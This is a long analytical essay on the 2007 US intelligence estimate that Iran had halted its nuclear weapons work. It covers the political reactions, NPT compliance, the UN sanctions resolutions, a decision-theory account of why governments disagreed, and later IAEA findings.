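The administration used the finding as proof that pressure works. Bush called it a "warning signal" and an opportunity to rally other governments. He said the estimate "talks about how a carrot-and-stick approach can work". The agencies had written only that some combination of threats and opportunities "might" persuade Iran to extend the halt, and they defined "might" to mean that they couldn't assess the likelihood.

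The administration's argument also had a gap, because its evidence that pressure worked came from 2003, when Bush thought Iran had "a more open-minded" government. Since then Iran had elected a new president and resumed enrichment, and Hadley himself described two years of resolutions and offers that had failed to stop it. The halt was some evidence that Iran's leaders responded to pressure, but the same leaders had since continued enrichment under greater pressure.

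Cheney was more careful than Bush about the difference between the two programs, and pointed interviewers to the footnote. But he went too far in saying that the estimate "doesn't deal with" enrichment, since the agencies had estimated when Iran could make enough uranium for a bomb. He later cited the estimate as showing that Iran "definitely had" a program to develop a warhead, according to ABC30, and said that the United States didn't know "whether or not they've restarted". That made it sound as if the agencies had no judgment on the question, when they had one for the period up to mid-2007, which Bush had presented as a certainty.

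Others thought the estimate showed that the intelligence agencies had failed again. At Bush's press conference, one reporter asked why anyone should trust the new intelligence if it differed from that of 2005. Bush answered that the agencies had made a "great discovery" and that the reforms after Iraq were working. Hadley argued that the agencies had been right to suspect a weapons program in 2005, because there had been one. His argument answers only part of the criticism, because the agencies had correctly inferred that Iran wanted a weapon at some point but didn't know that the work had stopped about a year and a half earlier.

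John Bolton objected to the estimate's first sentence. He argued that the agencies had committed a "sin of commission" by interfering in policy if they had meant it to restrain Bush, or a "sin of omission" if they had failed to notice how explosive it was. There is little evidence for the first charge, since the board had decided to keep the text secret. The second is fairer. Fingar admitted that people had worried that the judgment would leak and that readers would take it out of context. Treverton finds it hard to believe that nobody foresaw the effect on Congress, which would read the sentence even if the public did not.

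### Congress

The Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that Congress had not been a main reader of estimates in the past but was increasingly asking for them, perhaps because of its experience with the one on Iraq. Fingar believed better analysis had won back members' trust. He also suspected that some Democrats wanted estimates as "a stick with which to pummel the administration".

By Tuesday evening, according to CNN, Democrats were using the estimate to attack Bush over Iran, and some were using the issue against Hillary Clinton, then seeking the party's presidential nomination. Republicans were divided between anger at the analysts and relief that the estimate accused Iran of having run a weapons program. The accusations of bias were serious enough that Kerr issued a statement on "Analytic Integrity" on 8 December, listed in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's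 *2007 Press Releases 4th Qtr* (2007).

Republicans complained about the published text, and so did the Democrat Evan Bayh. At a Senate hearing in February, he told McConnell that it had had unintended consequences "damaging to the national security interests of our country".

### The effect on the military option

In his memoir, Bush wrote that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side". The 2016 essayist on Common Dreams thought Bush came close to admitting that he and Cheney had been planning a war for 2008 and that the estimate had helped prevent it. But Bush could have resented losing the military option without having a settled plan to use it. In public, Hadley said the administration was trying to avoid having to choose between using force and accepting an Iran on the path to a bomb.

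People at the time also saw the estimate as a constraint on the administration. In December 2007, Politico interviewers asked Cheney why the administration had released something that "might tie your hands". In March 2008, the Israeli analyst Ephraim Kam wrote in INSS's *The Devaluation of the National Intelligence Estimate of the Iranian Threat* that the estimate had at first undercut the military option, though he thought later criticism had partly loosened the constraint.

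It is much less clear whether an attack was likely before the estimate. The Nation's *NIE on Iran Signals a Presidency in Decline* mentioned, among several possibilities, reports that Robert Gates, the defense secretary, might have threatened to resign and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had come close to "mutiny" over plans for air strikes. If the reports were true, somebody was taking an attack seriously, but Bush already faced strong resistance from his own military.

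In 2007 Bush refused to bomb the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar without an imminent threat. Having applied that standard to Syria, he would have found it very hard to attack Iran after his own agencies announced that its weapons work had stopped. The same standard might have kept him from attacking Iran even without the announcement.

The estimate probably made a strike politically harder. To show that it prevented one, historians would need evidence that Bush abandoned a decision to attack, or something close to it, after 28 November. His complaint that the estimate tied his hands doesn't establish that it prevented a strike.

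Bush behaved as if the finding had done him some harm. In Jerusalem in January 2008, he said it had given some people the impression that the United States no longer saw a nuclear-armed Iran as a serious problem (Iran Watch's *Joint Press Conference with Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert* (2008)). Hadley insisted the next day that Bush had said the same things in private as in public, according to Iran Watch's *Press Briefing by Stephen Hadley on Israeli-Palestinian Peace Process* (2008). But an unnamed senior official told the journalist Michael Hirsh that Bush had "all but disowned the document" to the Israeli prime minister, according to a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Bush's Empire*.

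### McConnell's testimony in February 2008

On 5 February McConnell told the Senate Intelligence Committee that, given more time to think, "I probably would change a few things". He wished the text had made clear that only one part of Iran's program had halted. The New York Sun's *U.S. Spy Chief Retreats on Iran Estimate* described him as backing away from the finding. In the Middle East Forum's *Unintelligence on Iranian Nukes*, a critic wrote that McConnell had "backpedaled" and cited his admission that "because of intelligence gaps" the government could not be certain that Iran had stopped everything.

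That admission was not new, since the Energy Department and the Council had given the same reason for their doubts in the published key judgments. The *Financial Times* report, summarized by Daily Alert in *U.S. Intelligence Chief Corrects Impression Given by NIE on Iran* (Sevastopulo, 2008), was more accurate. McConnell was correcting the impression readers had taken from the estimate.

McConnell changed the emphasis further in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee later that month. Kam compared this testimony with the estimate and found that McConnell now stressed enrichment and long-range missiles. McConnell also left out the agencies' doubts about whether Iran was determined to have a bomb, and no longer added "if it decides to do so" when he discussed Iran's ability to build one. These omissions made Iran sound more dangerous but did not amount to a new judgment on its intentions,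 and Kam concluded that the estimate still basically represented the agencies' view.

McConnell withdrew none of the judgments, although some of the press mistook a change of emphasis in February 2008 for a retraction. In December 2007 the press had also mistaken a narrow finding about warhead work for a general reassurance about Iran. In January 2009 McConnell said that he stood by the conclusions and had no evidence that Iran had restarted its warhead work. He believed that Iran intended to have nuclear weapons, but he presented this as a personal belief that he could not prove.

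### The proposed remedies

Treverton suggests that the scope note, the one-page introduction to the judgments, should have opened with a "flashing light warning" that the estimate was not about Iran's civil nuclear program. The drafters had already put a similar warning in a footnote to the first sentence that hardly anyone noticed. An earlier warning might have helped congressional staff, but reporters looking for the main finding would probably have skipped it. Treverton's warning would also have been slightly wrong, because the agencies did discuss the civil program and estimated how soon it could yield enough uranium for a bomb. A more accurate warning would have been that the halt did not include the enrichment at Natanz.

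He also recommends writing key judgments on the assumption that someone will publish them. This would have prevented more of the problems of 2007 than any other proposal. McConnell, Fingar and Hadley all said that a text meant for the public would have looked different, and the drafters had known for months that an important judgment might change.

McConnell objected that publication would make analysts timid. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who advised the CIA on declassification, agreed, because an author expecting publication would find it hard not to wonder how a sentence would read in the *New York Times*. Michael Tanji, who had contributed to several estimates, replied that public opinion "does not enter into the calculus". The Iran estimate doesn't settle their disagreement. However, critics accused the analysts of writing for political effect even though the board had reviewed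 the text as a classified document, which shows that secrecy is poor protection against that charge.

Publication can also endanger sources. Harris reported in Government Executive that some weapons experts feared the agencies might lose the ability to notice a restart of the weapons work. However, the key judgments do not mention stolen notes or intercepted calls. Officials gave reporters those details afterward, partly to defend the finding. A fuller public explanation of the judgments might have made officials less tempted to defend them by describing the sources.

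Hadley wanted to replace phrases like "moderate confidence" with a chart. He imagined a pie chart in which each slice was a question the government had about Iran, sized by the question's importance and marked to show how much the agencies knew. The slice for "Is Iran enriching?" would have been larger than the one for "Is Iran weaponizing?" He also suggested a graph with likelihood on one axis and importance on the other.

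Either would have shown at a glance what the opening sentence concealed. But sizing the slices is difficult because importance to the United States is largely a policy question. If the White House chose the sizes, it could shrink an unwelcome finding, and if analysts chose them, they would invite Bolton's accusation of interfering in policy. One solution would be to size the slices by how much each activity affected the date of a first bomb, which is a technical judgment. Enrichment would still have had the largest slice. Readers would also need confidence levels to know how good the evidence is for each slice.

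In *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, Fingar instead argues that the controversy strengthens the case for delaying the release of assessments on contentious subjects and for protecting analysts' names. Anonymity might have spared Van Diepen some of the personal attacks, but it would have done little for Fingar, who testified and briefed in public.

Delay would have been a poor remedy. American diplomats would have kept asking other governments for sanctions on the basis of a published assessment that their own agencies no longer fully held, and Fingar agrees that Bush had to tell the world about the change. A long delay would also very likely have led to a leak. A delay of two or three weeks might have been worth the risk, but only if the Council had used it to write a separate public text and members of Congress had known from the start that one was coming.

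The White House also complained of being taken by surprise, and Treverton proposes a regular channel for intelligence officials to warn it of what is coming. It did get some warning in 2007, when McConnell spoke to Bush in August and Cheney and Hadley questioned the analysts in mid-November. But it lacked a plan for publishing the estimate.

### Two other first sentences

The original clause expressed "high confidence" that Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in fall 2003. The drafters could have given enrichment first place:

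> Iran is still enriching uranium, which will largely determine how soon it could build a nuclear weapon, but we judge with high confidence that it stopped designing one in fall 2003.

This sentence needs no footnote to explain what had stopped, and a reporter who quoted only the first half would have left readers worried instead of reassured. But officials who already knew about the enrichment would have had to read past it to reach the news. Bush's opponents could also have accused the agencies of burying that news, a damaging charge after Iraq. The sentence also does not say that the weapons work was secret, and "stopped" could still suggest a permanent end.

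Or they could have kept the new finding first and made it more precise:

> We judge with high confidence that Iran was secretly working to develop nuclear weapons until fall 2003 and then stopped, and with moderate confidence that it had not started again by mid-2007.

This wording puts the accusation before the halt, as Fingar and Hadley wanted, and shows that the agencies were less sure about the recent past. It would have suited the officials the board thought it was writing for. But like the original, it doesn't mention enrichment, which is a defect for public readers.

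Officials presented the findings in both orders in their remarks that week. Hadley began with the secret program on Monday and Bush began with enrichment on Tuesday, but reporters already had the printed text and asked about that. The first version would have been better for publication, since the worst misunderstanding was that Iran had stopped everything that could lead to a bomb. Hadley would still have faced the same opening question, because the key judgments ended with a table that set "determined to develop nuclear weapons" next to "halted".

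## Treaty compliance, sanctions and the response of other governments

The published key judgments contain no finding that Iran had broken a treaty. The agencies described what Iran had done and could do, and left others to compare this with Iran's commitments.

In 2007 Iran had three separate duties. Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty banned it from nuclear weapons work, Article III required it to meet safeguards obligations, and the UN Security Council had demanded since 2006 that it suspend uranium enrichment, even for peaceful purposes. A halt to warhead work was relevant mainly to Article II. It did not meet the Council's demand on enrichment, which the sanctions were meant to enforce.

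In one sentence of judgment A, reprinted in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*, the agencies grouped three steps that Iran took under pressure in 2003: halting the weapons program, announcing a suspension of declared enrichment, and agreeing to sign the Additional Protocol. The treaty required only the halt. Iran was free at that time to enrich uranium under inspection and to refuse the protocol. By late 2007 the suspension had become compulsory, and Iran had abandoned it.

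### Weapons work and Article II

The agencies judged with high confidence that Iranian military entities were working under government direction to develop nuclear weapons until 2003. If they were right, Iran very probably broke Article II. Some doubt remains because the treaty does not define "manufacture", and on a narrow reading the term would not cover engineers who had only modeled a warhead on a computer.

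The United States has long read the word "manufacture" more broadly. William Foster, the director of its arms control agency, told senators in 1968 that building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making components useful only in a nuclear explosive. He added that facts showing that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show noncompliance". The State Department adopted this purpose test in its 2005 report on treaty compliance, as Christopher Ford, who worked on nonproliferation in George W. Bush's State Department, recounts in the Hudson Institute's *Dumbing Down Iranian Compliance Analysis*.

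Governments rarely write down that they want a bomb, so in 2005 the department also listed signs from which it might infer the purpose:

- nuclear facilities that the state has not declared
- buying through front companies or with false paperwork
- more security than a civil plant needs
- safeguards violations that look deliberate
- a program that makes little sense for producing electricity and good sense for producing weapons

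In 2007 the agencies claimed to know of an actual weapons project, which is much better evidence of purpose than any of these signs. The estimate therefore gave the United States a stronger case than it had made in 2005 that Iran had violated Article II before the halt.

The estimate gave much less support to a charge that Iran was still breaking Article II in 2007. The agencies had moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the weapons work by the middle of that year, and they did not know whether it intended to develop nuclear weapons. Under the purpose test, their uncertainty about Iran's intent matters at least as much as the halt. Centrifuges meant for a bomb would break Article II even if all work on warheads had stopped, but the agencies could not support that finding without knowing what the centrifuges were for.

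No court or inspectorate could settle for everyone whether Iran had violated Article II, because the treaty provides no tribunal for that article and the IAEA's inspectors track nuclear material. In December 2009 the Congressional Research Service noted that the IAEA had found violations of Iran's safeguards agreement but had not stated definitively that Iran had pursued nuclear weapons. Each government had to reach its own view, using its own evidence and its own definition of "manufacture".

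### Undeclared material and Article III

The case under Article III was much stronger. Iran imported uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them, though it could have asked for an exemption for the smallest quantities if it had reported them. It also admitted to undeclared experiments in converting uranium, enriching it with lasers and separating plutonium. Iran changed its account as inspectors learned more. It first said that its centrifuge program began in 1997, then said that it began in 1985.

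On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 22 to 1 to find Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement. Twelve members abstained, including Russia and China. At the time, according to an issue brief by Langenbach for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, France, Germany and Britain were demanding "objective guarantees" that Iran would not misuse its program for military purposes. In February 2006 Russia and China joined the majority when the board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report the matter to the Security Council.

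The IAEA board could find Iran in noncompliance without showing that it had a weapons program. The board relied on inspections, samples and Iran's own admissions, so a new American judgment about warhead design could not undermine its finding. If anything, the estimate's footnote made Iran's violations look worse, because the agencies counted covert conversion and enrichment as part of the weapons program. Their judgment that this work had "probably" stopped was mildly reassuring, but Iran still had to account for what it had hidden.

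### The Council's demand

On 29 March 2006 the president of the Security Council issued a non-binding statement calling on Iran to suspend enrichment. The Council made the demand binding in Resolution 1696 on 31 July, and imposed its first sanctions in Resolution 1737 on 23 December. Treverton dates the Council's demand to June 2006, which does not match the Council's own documents. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany offered Iran a package of incentives that month, which may explain his date.

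Iran called the demand illegal because Article IV of the treaty affirms its right to peaceful nuclear energy. The usual answer is that under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's obligations to the UN prevail over its other agreements. The Council acted because the IAEA could not confirm that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The Council did not claim to have proof of a weapons program. Iran had to restore confidence, and evidence that it had stopped designing a warhead four years earlier was not enough to do so.

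Inspectors reported separately on Iran's compliance with its safeguards agreement and with the Security Council's resolutions. The IAEA's report of 15 November 2007, included in a collection by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), names both in its title. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, credited Iran with progress on some old questions and recorded that it had not suspended enrichment. In the estimate, published eighteen days later, the American agencies agreed that Iran was still enriching uranium, which put it in breach of the Council's resolutions.

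### The State Department's verdicts before and after 2007

The State Department has to report to Congress on how well other countries keep their arms control agreements. In these reports, officials apply treaty law to intelligence and other evidence, which analysts don't do in an intelligence estimate. The table gives the main verdicts on Iran's compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Report | Main period covered | Verdict |
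|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | December 2000 to December 2001 | Iran "is pursuing a program to develop nuclear weapons", and aspects of this "are in violation of Iran's NPT commitments" |
| August 2005 | January 2002 to December 2003 | Iran "is pursuing an effort to manufacture nuclear weapons" and sought and received help "in violation of Article II"; it also violated Article III |
| July 2010 | January 2004 to December 2008 | Iran's weapons program "was ordered halted" in fall 2003; violations of Article III and Council resolutions, but no finding of a current Article II violation |
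| August 2011 | January 2009 to December 2010 | Iran "is in violation of obligations under the NPT", its safeguards agreement and Council resolutions |
| June 2015 | 2014 | Iran "continued to be in violation of its obligations under the NPT" and its safeguards agreement, and "has not complied" with Council resolutions |

The department's 2005 report mainly covered 2002 and 2003, and its verdict is consistent with the agencies' later account for most of that period. But the department was wrong to write in the present tense that Iran "is pursuing" a weapon, since the agencies later judged that Iran had already stopped.

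The department did not issue another edition until July 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*. The new edition appalled Ford. Officials had cut the discussion of Article II from 639 words to 162 and dropped the list of warning signs. They repeated that Iran had "halted" its program but left out the estimate's footnote, called the weapons program "former," and made no finding that Iran was currently violating Article II. He concluded that the Obama administration had removed the standards to avoid applying them to Iran.

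The estimate offers a simpler explanation for why the 2010 report made no finding of a current violation. The report covered 2004 to 2008, and the agencies thought Iran had done no weapons work for at least the first three and a half of those years. They also didn't know Iran's intentions. Whatever the administration wanted from its diplomacy, a finding of a current violation would have been hard to reconcile with those judgments.

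But this doesn't explain why officials deleted the warning signs. They could have kept the list and written that the evidence was insufficient. Leaving out the footnote was also a serious mistake in a report on treaty compliance. It let readers think that Iran had stopped everything that might count as weapons work, even though the main unresolved legal question was the purpose of its enrichment.

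The Washington Times (2010) read the same report in nearly the opposite way, saying it showed that Iran "is secretly working on nuclear-missile warheads".

A year later, the department was firmer about Iran's past conduct. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2011) states that Iran had earlier received assistance "in the manufacture of nuclear weapons" in violation of Article II, and that the underlying issues "remain unresolved". It cites the 2005 and 2010 reports for this, but the passage Ford quotes from the 2010 report is weaker, referring to assistance that "could be used in" such manufacture.

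In 2011 the department repeated only the 2005 finding under Article II that Iran had received help, not the finding that Iran had itself tried to manufacture weapons. This is a strange choice, because the estimate supported the manufacturing charge better. The agencies did not mention foreign help in their judgment on Iran's past weapons work.

The headline verdicts also became less specific. A violation of "obligations under the NPT" could refer to Article II, Article III or both, and the State Department's *2015 Report on Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control* (2015) used much the same words. The United States was similarly vague when the treaty's members met in May 2010 to review it. The Article II section of its *United States Information Pertaining to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2010) named Iran among the parties that "have not complied with the Treaty's rules". The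 general wording made it easier for the United States to agree with governments that accepted the finding of safeguards violations but not the American account of a weapons program.

### Which parts other governments believed

Treverton recounts that Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, immediately called the estimate a "great victory" for his country. His government welcomed the judgment that Iran had no active weapons program and continued to deny ever having had one. But if press accounts of the intelligence are right, it was hard for Iran to accept the judgment and maintain that denial, because the Iranian officers' complaints that indicated a halt were also evidence that a program had existed.

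Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on 5 December that Russia had no information that Iran had been working on nuclear weapons even before 2003. He was rejecting a claim that the American agencies had made with high confidence and no dissent. The IAEA and Western governments now say that Iran had an organized program until 2003, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Russia had nevertheless voted for sanctions twice, which was consistent with Lavrov's statement because the Council had based them on enrichment and on unanswered questions from inspectors. If Russia believed there had been no weapons program to halt, the reported halt should not have changed its policy. The estimate could still help Russia politically by making it harder for American diplomats to argue that the matter was urgent.

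China's ambassador to the UN, Wang Guangya, said Council members would have to take the estimate into account because things had changed. He did not explain what had changed about enrichment, which the Council had ordered Iran to suspend. China also had a commercial interest in avoiding further sanctions. Within a week of the estimate's publication, the Chinese state oil company Sinopec signed a contract worth about $2 billion to develop Iran's Yadavaran oil field.

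ElBaradei had been warning for months that the dispute might lead to war. In an earlier statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, he described "a stalemate that urgently needs to be broken" and said governments had to defuse the confrontation. He welcomed the estimate as consistent with the IAEA's position that it had no concrete evidence of a current weapons program or of undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran, but said Iran still had to clarify important parts of its past and present work.

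The two positions differed more than he suggested. The American agencies said they had evidence that Iran had run a weapons program and stopped it. The IAEA reported that it had not found such a program, but Iran was no longer allowing the wider inspections under the Additional Protocol.

Britain, France and Germany drew almost the opposite conclusion from China's. The British prime minister's office said the estimate confirmed that Iran had sought nuclear weapons and showed that pressure was working. The French foreign ministry said Iran was still not meeting its obligations and that the pressure should continue. On 6 December Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, and Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, said after meeting in Paris that Iran remained a danger. The three governments had been demanding since 2003 that Iran stop enriching uranium, and it was still doing so.

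Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, told Israeli army radio on 4 December that Iran had apparently stopped its military program for a time in 2003 but, in Israel's opinion, had apparently since resumed it. The Americans had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the program, so an Israeli official could disagree without accusing them of gross error. Lavrov's disagreement implied a more serious error, because he disputed one of their firmest claims.

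### Whether the estimate weakened sanctions

Bush later wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. In January 2008 Phillips argued that the estimate's release had set back American efforts to contain Iran and eased the pressure that the agencies credited with stopping the weapons program. These claims can be roughly tested against the Council's record.

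| Resolution | Date | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | 14, 1, 0 | Binding demand to suspend enrichment; no sanctions |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 15, 0, 0 | Ban on many nuclear and missile supplies; first asset freezes |
| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15, 0, 0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14, 0, 1 | First mandatory travel ban; more asset freezes; calls for cargo inspections and vigilance over Iranian banks |
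| 1835 | 27 September 2008 | 15, 0, 0 | Earlier demands repeated; no new sanctions |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12, 2, 1 | Ban on selling Iran most heavy weapons; wider financial and shipping measures |

The estimate could not have caused most of the time that passed between Resolution 1747 and Resolution 1803, because 254 of those 345 days had passed before the United States published it. The table appears to support the critics because this interval, at more than eleven months, was much longer than the three months the Council took to get from Resolution 1737 to Resolution 1747.

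Diplomats already had another reason to wait, because Iran and the IAEA had agreed in August 2007 on a plan to resolve the inspectors' outstanding questions. In late September the six powers decided to finish a third sanctions resolution and bring it to a vote unless reports due in November from ElBaradei and Javier Solana, the European Union's foreign policy chief, showed a positive outcome.

The estimate could account for at most the remaining 91 days. Senior officials of the six powers had met in Paris on 1 December, two days before publication, to discuss the next resolution, and their foreign ministers agreed on the outline of a text in Berlin on 22 January. If the Council would otherwise have voted just before the end of December, the estimate delayed the vote by about nine weeks. Its effect may have been smaller, because Russia and China might have found other reasons to delay.

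The estimate may also have weakened Resolution 1803. In October 2007 the United States had imposed its own sanctions on three large Iranian banks, Melli, Mellat and Saderat, and it wanted strong international measures too. But the Council only called for vigilance in dealing with Iranian banks, in particular Melli and Saderat.

Russia and China had weakened draft Security Council resolutions long before the estimate. During about two months of negotiations over Resolution 1737, Russia secured an exemption for the reactor it was building at Bushehr, and a proposed travel ban became a request that states be vigilant. Resolution 1803, adopted after the estimate, went further than the earlier resolutions by making a travel ban mandatory for some Iranians.

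Judging by the Security Council vote, the estimate did little damage to support for sanctions. Only Indonesia abstained, saying it was not convinced more sanctions would help while Iran was cooperating with the IAEA. Libya, South Africa and Vietnam had also expressed doubts but voted in favor. Bush's complaint about the Europeans looks particularly weak, because in June 2008 the European Union froze the assets of Bank Melli, a step the Council had declined to take.

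The next round of sanctions came 27 months later, but the estimate was only one possible cause of the delay. Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 disrupted cooperation among the six powers, and Resolution 1835 added no new sanctions. President Obama then spent most of 2009 trying to negotiate with Iran.

The Security Council eventually passed Resolution 1929, its toughest on Iran, while the American finding still stood. In January 2010 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Ronald Burgess, said in an interview quoted by Treverton that the estimate's "bottom line assessments" still held true. Governments were persuaded by news about enrichment. Iran had built a secret enrichment plant near Qom, later known as Fordow, and had begun to enrich uranium up to 20 percent. Brazil and Turkey voted against the resolution because they had just negotiated a deal with Iran to exchange some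 of its enriched uranium for reactor fuel, not because of the finding that Iran had halted its weapons work.

The estimate probably delayed sanctions by some weeks and may have softened them, but it did not prevent them. The delay may not have mattered much. Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010) observed in April 2010 that since 2006 Iran had ignored calls to change course, despite the Security Council's enforcement measures. A resolution passed in December 2007 seems unlikely to have succeeded when those of 2006, March 2007 and March 2008 failed.

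The UN Security Council's sanctions ended under the 2015 nuclear agreement and returned in 2025 at the initiative of France, Germany and Britain (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition*, 2026).

### Why governments could agree on the evidence and still disagree

Governments can have the same intelligence and agree on how likely a weapons program is, yet still want different policies, for reasons that a simple rule from decision theory explains.

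Let *p* be the probability that Iran has an active weapons program. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, such as lost trade or an unnecessary crisis. Let *M* be the cost of missing a real program. A government that acts risks an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and one that does nothing risks *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

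If missing a real program is nine times as bad as a false alarm (*F* = 1, *M* = 9), the threshold is 0.1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as missing a real program (*F* = 9, *M* = 1), it is 0.9.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimate lowered every government's *p* from 0.8 to 0.3. The government with a threshold of 0.1 would act both before and after the estimate, and the one with a threshold of 0.9 would refuse both times. Only the government with a threshold of 0.5 would change its policy. A large change in the evidence can therefore leave most governments' policies unchanged, and officials who expected an intelligence finding to transform the debate at the UN would have overestimated its effect.

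Israel feared an Iranian bomb more than most countries did, so its threshold would be very low. China's would be higher, because it bought Iranian oil and was less afraid of a bomb. Both could reach their positions without misreading the intelligence, though Barak and Lavrov also disagreed with the Americans about the facts.

The threshold also depends on the action a government is considering. Mistaken sanctions cost money and damage goodwill, but a government can lift them, while a mistaken air strike kills people and may start a war. An official could reasonably think that a 30 percent chance of a weapons program justifies sanctions but not bombing. This is one reason the estimate could weaken the case for a strike more than the case for sanctions.

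The simple rule assumes that sanctions remove all the harm from a real program. If they remove only a fraction *r* of it, the threshold becomes *F* / (*F* + *r* × *M*). With *F* = 1, *M* = 9 and *r* = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 0.36, and a government that puts the probability at 0.3 should no longer act. Indonesia made an argument of this kind when it doubted that sanctions would help, and it could have accepted every American judgment and still abstained.

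The probability that Iran had a weapons program was only part of the question, because the Council had demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. Iran openly said that it was still enriching, so it was practically certain that it was defying the Council. Governments disagreed about how much that defiance mattered and what they would give up to stop it, and better intelligence about warheads could not have settled either point.

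A government that sees too many drawbacks in acting on evidence may prefer to dispute it. Ford's Hudson Institute essay gives an American example from the 1990s. Congress had passed laws that required sanctions for certain missile exports unless the president waived them. US intelligence learned that containers for Chinese M-11 missiles had reached Pakistan. According to Ford, the Clinton administration apparently avoided imposing the harshest penalties by arguing that nobody could prove there were missiles in the containers. Ford is a partisan critic, but he quotes Clinton's 1998 remark that automatic sanctions put "enormous pressure" on the executive branch to "fudge an evaluation of the facts".

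## What later evidence showed about the halt

In 2007 the evidence for the halt was secret, and readers outside the agencies could not check it. Since then the IAEA has published detailed accounts of Iran's weapons work, and Israel has stolen many of the program's files. Both support the estimate's central claim that Iran stopped an organized effort to build warheads in late 2003. They also make it likely that some of the work continued, and that Iran was again secretly building an enrichment plant before the estimate appeared.

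### The plant near Qom

On 25 September 2009 President Obama and the leaders of France and Britain announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran had reported the plant to the IAEA a few days earlier, probably because it had learned that the three governments already knew about it. The plant, Fordow, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to supply a small weapons program.

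The agencies had thought that Iran would probably make its bomb uranium at a covert site. Fordow supported that judgment but cast doubt on another, that Iran's covert enrichment work had probably stopped in 2003 and had not resumed by mid-2007. Iran told inspectors that it chose the site in the second half of 2007, which would be just late enough to be consistent with the second judgment. But the IAEA had satellite images of construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, later studied Iranian documents about the site and concluded that Iran had begun the tunnels as part of its weapons program, to make weapons-grade uranium. If he is right, Iran had resumed work on a hidden part of that program by 2006.

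Thomas Joscelyn of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favors pressure on Iran, argued early on that the plant proved the agencies wrong about covert enrichment-related work, which was half of the definition of a weapons program in the estimate's footnote. He made the case in *What Will It Take to Kill the 2007 National “Intelligence” Estimate*, published in the Washington Examiner. Construction in 2009 doesn't prove this, because the agencies had judged only the period up to mid-2007, but the construction in 2006 comes much closer. "Enrichment-related" is a broad term that seems to cover digging a tunnel for centrifuges, even though a defender could reply that digging a tunnel isn't enriching uranium.

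As with Natanz, the plant no longer fell under the footnote's definition once Iran declared it. On that wording, Iran restarted its nuclear weapons program in 2006, when it began excavating the site, and stopped it in 2009, when it disclosed the plant in a letter to the IAEA. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The Iran Nuclear NIE of 2007* (2010) that exposure had "effectively neutralized" the plant. He thought it had still deepened the suspicion that Iran wanted a source of bomb material separate from the uranium that inspectors were monitoring.

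### What the inspectors reported

The IAEA set out its evidence on weaponization in November 2011, drawing on intelligence from more than ten governments and its own inquiries. It described an organized effort called the AMAD Plan, led by the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. His engineers worked on high explosives, detonators, a neutron source to start the chain reaction, and a warhead for Iran's Shahab-3 missile. According to the information the IAEA received, senior officials stopped the plan abruptly with a "halt order" in late 2003. Staff stayed on to write up their results, and Iran then cleaned out or disposed of the equipment and workplaces.

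The dispute since then has mostly been about another sentence in the same report, quoted by The Washington Times (2015). The inspectors saw indications that some activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device "continued after 2003, and that some may still be ongoing". These included computer modeling of a nuclear device and experiments with the neutron source.

The newspaper claimed that this refuted the estimate. It did weaken the claim that Iran had stopped everything, but the IAEA had also reported the halt order, which the American agencies had announced four years earlier. Michael Hayden, the CIA director in 2007, told The Washington Times that the agencies had known of later work and considered it "limited, peripheral and dual-use". That is close to judgment D of the estimate, in which the agencies mentioned continuing research of limited use for nuclear weapons. Olli Heinonen, a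 former deputy director of the IAEA, objected that the "dual-use" label had hidden work that belonged to the weapons program.

Computer modeling is a good test of this disagreement because the footnote's definition listed weapon design first. In December 2015, after Iran's nuclear agreement with the major powers, the IAEA's final assessment dated the modeling to before 2004 and again to 2005–2009. If that is right, Iran was doing some design work during the years when the agencies said the program had stopped. The IAEA added that the calculations it had seen were incomplete and that some such modeling also serves conventional explosives. Hayden's description is therefore defensible, though "dual-use" understates the weapons purpose of modeling a nuclear device.

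The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had made a coordinated weapons-related effort before the end of 2003 and carried on some activities afterward. None of this work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The inspectors had no credible indications of such work after 2009. Hayden had predicted that summer that the inspectors wouldn't learn much more by the end of the year, but they did at least put an end date on the later activities, which in 2011 they had thought might still be going on.

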